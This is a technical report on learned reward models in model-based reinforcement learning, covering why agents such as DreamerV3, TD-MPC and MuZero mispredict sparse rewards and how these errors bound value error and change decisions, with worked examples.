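# Learned reward models in model-based reinforcement learning: why rewards are mispredicted and what can be done

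## How a world-model agent learns rewards and uses them

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot controller or a game player, learns a model of its environment and uses it to choose or practise its actions. In all reinforcement learning, the environment returns a number called a reward after each action, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. When the agent tries out actions inside its own model, the environment returns no reward, so the agent has to predict it and then plan or learn from the prediction as if it were real.

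*DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to push a block across a table into a bin. The robot receives a large reward at only one step, when the block first touches the bin. The simulator tracks every object, so it gives the reward at the right moment. But the agent sees the table through a camera whose angle hides the contact. The frames just before and after the contact look almost alike, and a person would also struggle to say which step earned the reward. The agent has to learn from recordings like these when to predict a reward.

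### The decision problem

Formally, such a task is a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the environment is in a state $w_t$, which the agent cannot see in full. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, here a camera image, and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then gives a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state $w_{t+1}$, drawn from a probability distribution that depends on $w_t$ and $a_t$. For the block task, $w_t$ must include the exact positions of the robot, block and bin, and whether the block has touched the bin before, since only the first contact earns a reward. If each observation revealed all of $w_t$, the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process.

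Lee and colleagues leave out the hidden state and write the reward as a function of all observations and actions so far. This convenient notation only loosely fits their own example. If the camera misses the contact, the history may determine only the probability of a reward at this step.

Since one image is not enough, the agent carries a summary forward. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as an internal state that the agent updates from its previous value, the last action and the new observation. In a world-model agent this summary is the latent state, a vector $s_t$. The policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ gives the probability of each action in that latent state, and training adjusts it to maximise the expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

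$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.997, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.74. The critic is a second network, $v(s_t)$, which estimates the expected return from a latent state under the current policy. Some algorithms use a version $Q(s_t, a_t)$ that also takes the next action as input.

### The parts of a world model

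DreamerV3, an agent developed mainly at Google DeepMind, has all the usual parts of a world-model agent. Its latent state combines a recurrent memory $h_t$ with a random sample $z_t$ of discrete codes, and five networks operate on them (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*).

- The encoder takes the memory $h_t$ and the current observation and produces $z_t$.
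- The latent dynamics compute the next memory $h_{t+1}$ from $h_t$, $z_t$ and the action. They also predict, from $h_{t+1}$ alone, what $z_{t+1}$ will be.
- The reward model reads $s_t = (h_t, z_t)$ and outputs a predicted reward $\hat r_t$.
- The continuation predictor estimates whether the episode goes on after this step, so that the agent does not count rewards beyond its end.
- The decoder reconstructs the observation from the latent state. It serves only to make the latent state informative, and several other agents do without it.

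The term "reward model" is better known from language-model training, where it means a network that learns from human judgements which answers people prefer. Murphy treats that kind separately, in a chapter on language models. In this report, the environment defines the reward rather than human preferences, so the reward model only has to reproduce the number that the environment supplied for each recorded step.

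The reward model receives different inputs during training than when the agent uses it. In DreamerV3's training, the encoder has just updated the latent state with the current observation, so if the image shows the block slipping behind the rim of the bin, the reward model can use that clue. An imagined rollout has no images, so the latent dynamics model's prediction $\hat z_t$ replaces the encoder's $z_t$, and the reward model can use only the clues that prediction contains. Hafner and colleagues add a loss that pulls the distributions of $\hat z_t$ and $z_t$ together, but accurate reward predictions on recorded data do not guarantee equally accurate ones in imagination.

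This mismatch is a design choice, and some world models avoid it. TD-MPC, a planning agent for continuous control, encodes only the first observation of each training sequence and then rolls its latent dynamics forward (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022, *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*). It trains the reward model on the predicted latent states, which are the kind of input the reward model receives during planning.

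Reward prediction can also shape the latent state, because its loss sends gradients back into the encoder and the dynamics. How much this matters depends on what else trains them. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues blocked one source of gradients at a time in DreamerV3 and found that the agent relies mostly on those from the reconstruction loss (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2024 revision). In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) replaced reconstruction with a prediction of the next observation's embedding and tested the agent on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with sparse rewards. Their agent scored 16.2%, which fell to 12.7% when they stopped the reward model's gradients from reaching the rest of the world model.

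### Losses for training the reward model

The simplest loss is the squared error, $(\hat r - r)^2$, which TD-MPC uses. Its best constant prediction for a set of rewards is their average. Its gradient is proportional to the error, so missing a reward of 100 produces a gradient a hundred times as large as missing a reward of 1. Hafner and colleagues warn that training with this loss can diverge when targets are large. The absolute error, $|\hat r - r|$, has a gradient of the same size whatever the error, and its best constant prediction is the median. They report that learning stagnates with this loss.

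Their first answer is to compress the target. The symlog transform and its inverse, symexp, are

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1), \qquad \text{symexp}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,(e^{|x|}-1).$$

Symlog compresses rewards, mapping 0 to 0, 1 to 0.69, 100 to 4.62 and −100 to −4.62. The network learns to predict the compressed reward using a squared-error loss, and symexp converts its output back into a reward. Symlog barely changes small rewards and keeps large ones from dominating the gradient, but averaging on the compressed scale can bias the prediction when the reward is random.

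The second approach treats reward prediction as classification instead of regression. The network outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of bins, and the predicted reward is the average of the bin positions weighted by those probabilities. The training target is a two-hot vector, which is zero everywhere except at the two bins on either side of the true reward. The weights on those two bins sum to 1, with more weight on the closer bin.

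For example, suppose three neighbouring bins are at 0, 1.72 and 6.39, which are symexp of 0, 1 and 2 (real agents space them more finely), and the true reward is 5. The reward falls between the second and third bins, which are 4.67 apart. The third bin gets (5 − 1.72)/4.67 = 0.70 of the weight and the second gets 0.30, so the target is (0, 0.30, 0.70). The weighted average of the bin values is 0.30 × 1.72 + 0.70 × 6.39, which equals 5 up to rounding.

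The network then minimises the cross-entropy between its probabilities and this target. This loss depends on the probabilities and not on the positions of the bins, so the size of the reward doesn't affect the size of the gradient. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) found, in the first version of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, that classification sped up the critic's learning, especially with sparse rewards. They suggest this is because sparse rewards and returns cluster around two values. They use the same loss for the reward model.

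A randomly initialised reward model can predict large false rewards before it has learned anything, which delays learning. DreamerV3 therefore starts with the output weights at zero. All bins then have equal probability, and since they lie symmetrically around zero, the first predictions are zero.

### What four algorithms do with predicted rewards

DreamerV3 trains its policy, or actor, inside the world model. It takes latent states from recorded experience as starting points and lets the actor and the latent dynamics run on for 15 imagined steps. The reward model labels every step with $\hat r_t$. From these labels, the continuation predictions $\hat c_t$ and the critic's estimates, the agent computes a target return for each step, working backwards from the end of the rollout:

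$$G^\lambda_t = \hat r_t + \gamma \hat c_t\left((1-\lambda)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, G^\lambda_{t+1}\right).$$

At the last step, the target is the critic's estimate. The parameter $\lambda$, here 0.95, sets how much the target depends on the chain of predicted rewards rather than on the critic's estimate one step ahead. The critic learns to predict $G^\lambda_t$, and the actor learns to make actions more likely when $G^\lambda_t$ exceeds the critic's estimate.

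In the January 2023 version of the agent, the critic trained only on these imagined rollouts, and the real rewards trained only the reward model. Lee and colleagues were describing that version when they wrote that the critic receives its signal "exclusively through the reward model." This is no longer true of the version published in 2025, in which Hafner and colleagues also train the critic on recorded sequences with their real rewards, to help in environments where rewards are hard to predict. These sequences have a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for the imagined ones. A real reward that the reward model misses can therefore still raise the critic's estimates. The actor still learns only from imagined rollouts, so such a reward affects it only through the critic.

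TD-MPC divides the labour differently. Its critic $Q$ learns from real rewards: the target for each recorded step is the reward the environment paid plus the discounted value of the next latent state. Predicted rewards come in when the agent acts. At every step, the planner

1. draws many candidate action sequences of length $H$ from a normal distribution, and adds some proposed by a learned policy;
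2. rolls each one out with the latent dynamics and scores it by the predicted rewards along the way plus the critic's value at the end, $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \hat r_t + \gamma^H Q(s_H, a_H)$;
3. keeps the best-scoring sequences, moves the normal distribution towards them, and repeats.

After a fixed number of rounds, the agent executes the first action of the resulting sequence and plans again. An error in $\hat r_t$ changes which sequence the planner selects. The error does not enter the critic's targets directly, but it can affect them indirectly because the selected actions determine what experience the agent collects.

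MuZero, DeepMind's agent for board games and Atari video games, searches a tree of possible futures (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). It encodes past observations into a latent state at the root. Each simulation walks down the tree, choosing at every node the action with the best mix of estimated value, prior probability and novelty, until it reaches a new node. There the model predicts the reward of the step just taken and the value of the new latent state, and the search stores the reward on the branch. The search then goes back up the path. At each branch, it adds the discounted predicted rewards below it to the value at the end, and averages the result into the branch's estimate. The more often the search visits an action, the more likely the agent is to choose it in the real game.

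MuZero's reward model learns from real rewards over five steps unrolled from each encoded position. Its value targets combine real rewards for several steps with a value from a later search, which itself includes predicted rewards. The policy learns to imitate the search. Reward prediction matters little in Go, chess and shogi, because the only reward is the result at the end of the game. In Atari, where points can come at any moment, predicted rewards affect both the choice of action and the training targets. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore used squared error for the board games and a cross-entropy loss for Atari, which they found more stable when rewards vary in scale.

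*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), which trains an ensemble of networks and uses no encoder or search. Each network predicts the next state and the reward together as a normal distribution. The agent picks a real state from its records and runs the current policy forward for a few steps, using a randomly chosen member of the ensemble to predict each transition. It saves these transitions, including the predicted rewards, and uses soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, to train a critic and a policy on them. Starting from real states and stopping early limits how far errors in the predicted state can accumulate. It doesn't prevent a wrong reward on the first step, which goes into the critic's training data like any other reward.

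### The current generation of agents

DreamerV3 appeared in *Nature* in April 2025 with results on more than 150 tasks under a single configuration. In one task, it learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. The agent receives rewards there only at a dozen milestones, apart from tiny ones for changes in health. Hauri and Zenke still used DreamerV3 as the baseline for their variant in 2026.

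*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) is the usual comparison for continuous control. It kept the planner and the critic trained on real rewards, but replaced the squared error with classification on a logarithmic scale because reward sizes differ so much between tasks. One set of hyperparameters then worked for 104 tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but lists robustness and transfer between tasks as open problems.

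Dreamer 4 relies on predicted rewards more heavily than DreamerV3 does. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) trains it to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from a fixed set of recordings, with no access to the game during training. The reward model keeps the two-hot loss and learns to predict the rewards of several coming steps at once. The policy first imitates the recorded actions, then improves on imagined rollouts, where it and the critic learn only from predicted rewards. DreamerV3 can pursue a wrongly predicted reward, fail to receive it, and add that experience to its training data. Dreamer 4 cannot correct its reward predictions this way during training, and has only a penalty that keeps the policy close to the behaviour it learned by imitation.

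## Why hidden or random timing makes rewards hard to predict

A reward model's accuracy is limited by the latent state it takes as input. Ideally, that state would be sufficient, meaning that the rest of the history adds nothing to the prediction of future observations and rewards. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) realistically assumes that the learned latent state only approximates a sufficient one. When the approximation omits something that determines the reward, situations with different rewards end up with the same latent state, or nearly the same. This is called state aliasing, and it forces the reward model to make the same prediction for all of them.

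In a small version of the block task, the block touches the bin on exactly one of five consecutive steps, each equally likely, and the environment gives a reward of 1 on that step. The agent can tell that it is inside the five-step window but not which step gives the reward, so at every step the chance of a reward is 0.2. An agent can be unable to predict the rewarded step for different reasons, and the fix depends on the reason.

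### What the latent state can be missing

In the block example, the camera misses the contact. Memory helps only if earlier frames contain a clue, such as the block's speed before it went out of sight, which might narrow the possible steps from five to two. More episodes from the same camera would only improve the reward model's estimate of how likely each step is. A second camera or a touch sensor would solve the problem by detecting the contact.

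In the survival game Crafter, the missing information is what the player has already done. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) defines 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, placing a table or eating a cow. The game gives a reward of 1 only the first time the player unlocks each achievement in an episode. If a player collects wood five times, the five moments look much alike, with a tree in front of the player and one more piece of wood in the inventory, yet only the first is rewarded. The rule is not random, but if the latent state holds no record of earlier wood, the reward model has the same problem as in the five-step window, because nothing in its input shows which of the five identical steps is rewarded.

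The image holds some clues because it shows the inventory. Tools stay there once the player has made them, so a player who holds a wooden pickaxe has already made one. An empty wood slot is less informative, because the player may never have had any wood or may have used it up. Eating a cow leaves no trace except a higher food level. The environment keeps exact achievement counts, but under the rules the agent may not observe them.

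Hafner and colleagues made the opposite choice for their Minecraft task, where each milestone is also rewarded only once per episode. They gave the agent a list of the largest number of each item it has held since the episode began, so the agent can see which milestones it has already reached without having to remember them.

Another approach keeps the history in an explicit automaton called a reward machine. It runs alongside the environment, changes state when certain events happen, and determines the reward from its state and the event. For wood, it needs two states, "none yet" and "already collected", and it gives a reward of 1 when it moves from the first to the second. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, build a model-based algorithm on reward machines. The algorithm learns the environment's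 transitions, which do not depend on the history, separately from the reward, which the machine tracks. They prove that it reaches a near-optimal policy with high probability, after a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Tracking Crafter's achievements would take 22 two-state reward machines side by side, or a single machine with about four million states. For an agent that works from images, the harder problem is giving the machine a reliable signal for each event, because the agent would first have to learn to recognise the events. Trapasso and colleagues avoid neural networks and sort continuous states into buckets by hashing, so a developer could not simply attach their method to DreamerV3.

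Random timing causes a different problem from lost history. Suppose that the bin has a lid that opens after a random delay of one to five steps, and that the reward comes when it opens. If the camera shows the lid, the reward model can easily predict the reward on recorded data, because each new frame shows whether the lid has just opened. In imagined rollouts, the latent dynamics have to predict when it opens. DreamerV3 samples its latent states, so the lid can open at a specific step in an imagined rollout, and the reward model can predict the full reward there. That step will usually be wrong in a single rollout, but across many rollouts the rewards come at the right rate. MuZero's dynamics compute only one next latent state for each action. That state has to represent every possible delay, so the best prediction from it is 0.2 at each step. If the size of the reward is also random and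 the environment never shows the result, sampling latent states doesn't help either.

Rewards can also depend on both chance and history. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), ordinary reward machines work poorly when rewards are noisy. Either no machine fits the agent's experience, or the learned machine grows too large because it encodes the noise as structure. The paper proposes a machine that draws its rewards from probability distributions.

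*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that MuZero's reward predictions had large errors "even with enough data". The paper attributes this to aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that more data cannot remove. That diagnosis seems doubtful for their benchmark. Atari games are nearly deterministic, as Hafner points out, so an agent can roughly memorise its action sequences. The apparent randomness may come from detail that the model has lost.

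Ye and colleagues describe that kind of loss in rollouts too, and call it "state aliasing". Each predicted latent state is the input for the next, so errors accumulate. After a few steps, the predicted states may no longer distinguish situations that the encoder kept apart, such as the last moments before a player in Pong loses the ball.

MuZero and TD-MPC train their reward models on such blurred states, so the models can learn to predict 0.2. DreamerV3 trains its reward model only on the encoder's states. If those states show the contact clearly, the model learns to output 0 or 1, and its training doesn't determine what it will output for a blurred state in between.

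Two features of DreamerV3's design allow such states. One is a threshold in the loss that trains the latent dynamics to match the encoder. Hafner and colleagues switch this loss off wherever the two distributions are within 1 nat of each other (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Predicting a yes-or-no fact at even odds adds 0.69 nats to the difference. So if the dynamics predict everything else in the latent state well, they can predict one such fact, such as whether the block has touched the bin, at even odds without penalty. How often this happens in practice is unclear, since other unpredictable details of the image also count toward the 1 nat.

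The dynamics also sample the parts of the latent state separately. Suppose two discrete codes both record the contact, so they should always agree, and the dynamics give each a probability of 0.2. Independent draws make them disagree 32% of the time and agree on a contact only 4% of the time, and the reward model has never seen a state in which they disagree. Hafner and colleagues counter this with a loss that makes the encoder's codes easier to predict. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) instead refines the predicted codes so that they are consistent with each other, and gives Crafter's randomness as the reason.

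| Why the timing is missing | Memory | More data | Another sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event is outside the observation | Helps if earlier frames hold a clue | Only improves the estimate of the odds | Cures it |
| The reward depends on earlier events | Cures it | Helps the agent learn what to remember | Cures it if it shows what has already paid |
| Chance decides | No help with a fresh draw | Only improves the estimate of the odds | Shows the draw afterwards, not before |
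| The rollout blurs distinct states | No help once the dynamics have lost the detail | Helps as far as the dynamics can learn the detail | Little help, since rollouts have no observations |

### The best prediction when the step is unknown

In the plain five-step window, the agent has no clue about when the reward will come. A reward model could predict the full reward of 1 at a single step, predict zero throughout, or spread the reward evenly. Choosing a single step is right one time in five. Otherwise it produces two errors of 1, a missed reward and a false one, so its expected squared error over the window is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Predicting zero gives a squared error of 1, from the missed reward. Predicting 0.2 at every step gives 0.8² = 0.64 on the rewarded step and 4 × 0.2² = 0.16 on the other four, for a total of 0.8.

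| Prediction over the five steps | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at one fixed step, 0 elsewhere | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0 at every step | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 at every step | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The result for squared error is an instance of a general rule. For any prediction $f$ that the model makes from a latent state $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-r)^2 \mid s\right] = \text{Var}(r \mid s) + \left(f - \mathbb{E}[r \mid s]\right)^2.$$

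The variance term does not depend on the prediction. Here it is 0.16 per step, or 0.8 over the window, and training cannot reduce the loss below that unless the latent state changes. The other term is zero only when $f$ equals the conditional mean, which is the average reward over all situations that share this latent state.

Predicting the conditional mean of the reward at each step preserves the expected sum of rewards. In the example, the five predictions of 0.2 add up to the single reward of 1, so the model gets the total right without predicting when the reward arrives. With a discount factor of 0.997, moving a reward by four steps changes its contribution to the return by about 1%.

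The predicted rewards add up to the right total on average, but not in every episode. For example, the agent might also see a lamp that lights up on the step after the contact and stays on. While the lamp is dark, the chance of a reward rises with each step, from 1/5 to 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and finally 1. Once it is lit, the right prediction is 0. The lamp reduces the expected squared error from 0.8 to 0.54. The predictions add up to only 0.2 if the contact comes on the first step and 2.28 if it comes on the last, but the average total over the five cases is still exactly 1.

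Absolute error does not have this property. It is minimised by predicting the median, which is 0 for a reward that comes with probability 0.2. Under this loss, the best prediction at a step is nonzero only if the reward is more likely than not to come at that step. No step in the five-step window meets that condition, so the best prediction is 0 at all five and the predicted total omits the whole reward.

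### Does squared error make the model omit rewards?

Lee and colleagues proposed reward smoothing because they hypothesised that a reward model minimises its squared error by omitting sparse rewards entirely, since predicting a reward one step early or late gives a larger error than predicting none. A mistimed spike does have a larger error (2) than a row of zeros (1), but omitting the reward doesn't minimise the error, because the network can also output values in between. Predicting a reward of 0.2 on a single step gives an expected error of 0.96, and spreading the reward over the window lowers the error further.

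Squared error alone therefore makes a model spread a predicted reward over several steps, so a model that predicts no reward at all must have some further problem. One possibility is that far more than five steps are indistinguishable in its latent state. If a reward is equally likely on any of $N$ indistinguishable steps, the best prediction is $1/N$ of it at each step. Compared with predicting zeros, this reduces the squared error by only a fraction $1/N$, which is 20% for five steps but 2% for fifty.

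In the RoboDesk task that Lee and colleagues used, a simulated robot arm works through three jobs at a desk. An episode lasts 300 agent steps, and each completed job adds a reward of 300 to ordinary rewards that typically lie between 0 and 10 per time step. If the latent state held no trace of a job's completion, the exact conditional mean would be an extra 1 per agent step for each completed job, which is too small to recognise on a plot as a prediction of the 300. Lee and colleagues also found that enlarging the reward model made almost no difference, which fits a lack of information in its input better than a lack of capacity.

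Scarce rewards also make the model more likely to predict zero. DreamerV3's reward model starts out predicting zero, and if only a handful of many thousands of steps are rewarded, few training examples train it to predict anything else. It may also memorise the few rewarded frames and then predict zero on new ones. Lee and colleagues got better results by replaying rewarded sequences more often, so scarcity was probably part of the problem, but smoothing helped more.

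The hypothesis also concerns squared error, but DreamerV3 uses a two-hot loss. Under the two-hot loss, the best prediction for a step in the window gives a probability of 0.2 to the reward and 0.8 to zero. A model that gave the reward only 0.01 would have a cross-entropy of 0.93 per step instead of 0.50 (counting the two bins next to the reward as one), which is 86% above the minimum. Under squared error, predicting zero at every step is only 25% above the minimum. If DreamerV3 still omits rewards, the cause is more likely to be the latent state, the data or the way the agent converts the probabilities into a single number.

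Crafter is partially observable, although Lee and colleagues describe it as "deterministic and fully-observable". Its map has 64 × 64 cells, and the image shows 9 × 7 of them, about 1.5%. At night the view is even more restricted, and noisy. Hafner states that the local view makes the game partially observed, and *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) also calls the agent's view only partially observable. DreamerV3 also missed most rewards in Crafter, but this doesn't show that rewards can be missed without hidden information or chance.

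Creatures also move at random. An integer seed fixes every random event in an episode, but the agent never sees the seed, so these events are random from its perspective. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* describes the game's dynamics as non-deterministic.

The hidden record of achievements matters a great deal for predicting the reward on a recorded step. Most of the hidden map matters little, because unlocking an achievement usually involves something next to the player. The model may therefore miss rewards in Crafter because it lacks the history of achievements. A researcher could test this by giving the reward model the achievement counts, which it is normally not allowed to see, and checking whether it still misses the rewards. Some of the apparent misses may also be rewards that the model spread over several steps. Lee and colleagues count a reward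 as predicted only if the model predicts more than half of it at the exact step. A model that correctly predicted 0.2 for each of five look-alike pieces of wood would miss the reward every time by this measure.

### How compression can shrink an uncertain reward

For large rewards, how the model converts its predicted distribution into a single number can matter more than anything else in the loss. DreamerV3 compresses rewards with the symlog function, so it has to both average over the possible rewards and undo the compression, and the order of these two steps changes the result.

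If we leave out the ordinary rewards for now, a five-step window with a reward of 300, as in RoboDesk, has a true mean of 60 per step. On the compressed scale, 300 becomes ln 301 = 5.71. A model that averages on that scale gets 0.2 × 5.71 = 1.14, which converts back to $e^{1.14} - 1$, or about 2.1. Over the whole window, its predictions add up to about 11 instead of 300.

In general, for a reward $R > 0$ that comes with probability $p$ and is otherwise zero, averaging first gives

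$$(1+R)^p - 1 \quad \text{instead of} \quad pR.$$

The bias is much larger for large rewards. For Crafter's reward of 1 at $p = 0.2$, the prediction is 0.15 instead of 0.20, which hardly matters. For a reward of 300, the prediction is 169 instead of 270 even when the model assigns 90% probability to the step. The bias disappears only when the timing is certain, so it most affects rewards that are already hard to predict.

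The DreamerV3 paper changed on this point between versions. In the January 2023 version, Hafner and colleagues space the bins evenly on the compressed scale, average their positions and then apply symexp. They give this formula for the critic and add that the reward model uses the same approach. In the version published in 2025, they apply symexp to the bin positions first and then average, which gives the correct 60. One sentence in the 2025 version still mentions a squared error on symlog values for the reward model, which would bring the bias back, but the detailed description and the list of changes both specify the two-hot loss with the corrected average.

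The network learns nearly the same probabilities in both versions, 0.8 on zero and 0.2 on the bins around 300, and only the last formula differs. A developer could therefore correct the predictions of a reward model trained the old way to within a fraction of a percent without retraining it, but a policy trained on the old predictions would still need more training.

Both orders are still used in public code. *SymExpTwoHot*, a module in PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library TorchRL, averages the uncompressed values. A small third-party reimplementation, *Source code for world_models.utils.dreamer_utils*, still averages bin positions on the compressed scale. It is worth checking which order an implementation uses before blaming the latent state for missing rewards.

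This bias may also affect the evidence for omission. Lee and colleagues used the 2023 agent, and both RoboDesk and their Hand task, in which a robot hand turns a block to a series of target orientations, give a reward of 300 for each success. They also tried squared error, but they applied it to symlog values, which has the same bias. If their code followed the formula in the 2023 paper, a reward model could have learned the odds perfectly and still have seemed to ignore the bonus. For example, if every step of the window also had an ordinary reward of 5, that formula would predict about 12 where the true mean is 65. The bias is too small to explain the misses in Crafter, where each achievement gives a reward of 1.

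## How reward errors change what the agent does

An agent adds up predicted rewards into returns and favours the actions with the highest returns, so a reward error matters only if it changes how the actions compare. The theoretical limit on the error in these returns is far too pessimistic for sparse rewards, but its derivation shows how reward errors build up.

### The standard bound on value error

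Take a fixed policy and let $V(s)$ be its expected return from state $s$ in the environment, and $\hat V(s)$ its expected return in the world model. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that every predicted reward is within $e$ of the true one. Suppose also that the predicted next-state probabilities $\hat P$ differ from the true $P$ by at most $\epsilon$, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. The gap between the two values then has three parts:

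$$V(s)-\hat V(s) = \big(R(s)-\hat R(s)\big) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'|s)-\hat P(s'|s)\big)V(s') + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s)\big(V(s')-\hat V(s')\big).$$

The first part is the reward error at this step, which is at most $e$. The last part is the same gap one step later, so it is at most $\gamma D$, where $D$ is the largest gap in any state.

The middle part is the cost of expecting the wrong next state. Values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting the midpoint of that range from every value leaves the sum unchanged. What remains of each value is at most $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ in size, and the middle part is therefore at most $\gamma\epsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$. Putting the three limits together and solving for $D$ gives

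$$D \le \frac{e}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A reward error changes the predicted return by at most $e$ each time it occurs. A transition error can put the agent in a state with a lower expected return, so its term has the extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount of 0.997, the bound multiplies $e$ by 333 and $\epsilon$ by about 55,000.

Researchers call this result the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, for an exploration algorithm that must determine when it has visited a state often enough to rely on its model there. Their version looks different because it sets a single tolerance for rewards and transition probabilities, which shrinks with the square of both the number of states and the horizon. The derivation above follows *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the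 Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), which takes it from lecture notes by Nan Jiang.

Lobel and Parr also show that the transition term is too large, because it keeps counting probability that has already gone to the wrong states. They prove a bound that no one can improve:

$$D \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-e}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)}.$$

With a discount of 0.997, perfect rewards and a transition error of $\epsilon = 0.01$, the older bound allows a value error of 554, although no value can exceed 333. The newer bound allows 208. If the transitions are perfect, both bounds reduce to $e/(1-\gamma)$. The value error reaches this limit if the model underestimates the reward by $e$ at every step.

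*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the lemma that reward error is "not severe" compared to transition error. That is true when the two errors are equal in size, which is rarely the case with sparse rewards. A reward model that misses a bonus of 300 has $e = 300$ even if it is exact everywhere else, and the bound allows a value error of 100,000. If the agent would have collected the bonus once, 20 steps from now, the actual value error is 282.

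When the transitions are right, the value error has an exact formula, which is more useful here than a bound:

$$\hat V(s) - V(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t - r_t\right].$$

The value sums predicted rewards, so errors of opposite sign cancel. Predicting a reward a few steps early or late therefore barely changes the value, but omitting a reward leaves an error that nothing cancels.

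### Errors in a rollout of fixed length

Agents plan or train on rollouts of limited length, which makes the errors easier to count. Song and Cai (2026) mainly study environments made of connected nodes in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, but an appendix covers ordinary latent states. They assume that each step of the latent dynamics adds an error of at most $\epsilon_F$ and multiplies existing errors by at most $L_F$. They also assume that the predicted reward changes by at most $L_R$ per unit of distance between latent states and is within $\epsilon_R$ of the true reward when the latent state is correct.

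If the dynamics neither stretch nor shrink errors ($L_F = 1$), the latent state after $k$ steps is off by at most $k\epsilon_F$. The reward model reads its prediction from that wrong state, so the prediction is off by at most $L_R k\epsilon_F + \epsilon_R$. Adding this up over $H$ steps without discounting gives

$$|\hat G - G| \le \epsilon_R H + L_R\,\epsilon_F\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

The reward model's own error grows in proportion to the length of the rollout, and the error from wrong latent states grows with the square of that length. For a 15-step DreamerV3 rollout, the bound on their sum is $15\,\epsilon_R + 105\,L_R\epsilon_F$. Lobel and Parr find the same pattern for errors in transition probabilities, with a term in $H(H-1)/4$.

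The bound on the error from simulation grows with the square of the number of steps when the agent adds up a reward at every step. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) analyses agents that simulate $H$ steps and then score only the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. For these agents, the simulation contributes at most $H$ times its error per step.

The size of the quadratic term depends on $L_F$ and $L_R$. The latent error can grow exponentially when $L_F$ is above 1 and levels off when it is below 1. Song and Cai found the milder case in tests on synthetic graphs, where five of six models had a lower median error 32 steps ahead than one step ahead. $L_R$ is large for a sparse reward. Suppose the latent states just before and at the contact with the bin are 0.1 apart, and the reward model has to output 0 for the first and 300 for the second. Then $L_R$ is at least 3,000, and a latent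 error of 0.001 per step allows a return error of 315 over 15 steps, which is more than the bonus. With complete state aliasing, the error appears in $\epsilon_R$ instead.

### When an error changes the decision

None of these bounds depends on the options the agent is choosing between, but an error changes the decision only if it changes which option ranks first. For example, if a reward model adds 1 to every reward in a task that never ends, every value is wrong by 333 but the best policy stays the same. In a task with episodes, the same error would reward the agent for prolonging them.

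*Predict the Reward, Not the World* states that the agent still chooses the best option if its value exceeds the second-best option's by more than twice the largest value error. The factor of two allows for the worst case, in which the model underestimates the best option and overestimates another. Lobel and Parr prove a bound on the loss when the choice does change. In the environment, the policy that is best in the model falls short of the optimal policy's value by at most twice the value error.

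The following example uses a discount of 0.997 and rewards about the size of those in RoboDesk. If the agent stays where it is, it earns 5 a step. If it leaves for the next job, it earns 3 a step for 20 steps and then a bonus of 300. From then on it earns 5 a step either way.

Leaving costs 2 a step for 20 steps, which comes to

$$2 \times \frac{1-0.997^{20}}{1-0.997} = 38.9$$

after discounting. The bonus is worth $0.997^{20} \times 300 = 282.5$ at the moment of the decision, so leaving is better by about 244. Now let the reward model predict a bonus of $\hat B$ instead of 300. The agent still leaves if $0.942\,\hat B > 38.9$, so the choice flips to staying once the predicted bonus falls below about 41.

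| Predicted bonus | Value of leaving minus value of staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (correct) | +244 | Leave |
| 150 | +102 | Leave |
| 60 | +18 | Leave |
| 41 | 0 | Tie |
| 10 | −29 | Stay |
| 0 | −39 | Stay |

The reward model can underpredict the bonus by up to 86% without changing this decision. The general rule guarantees the right choice only if the predicted bonus is at least about 171, because it also allows for an error in the value of staying.

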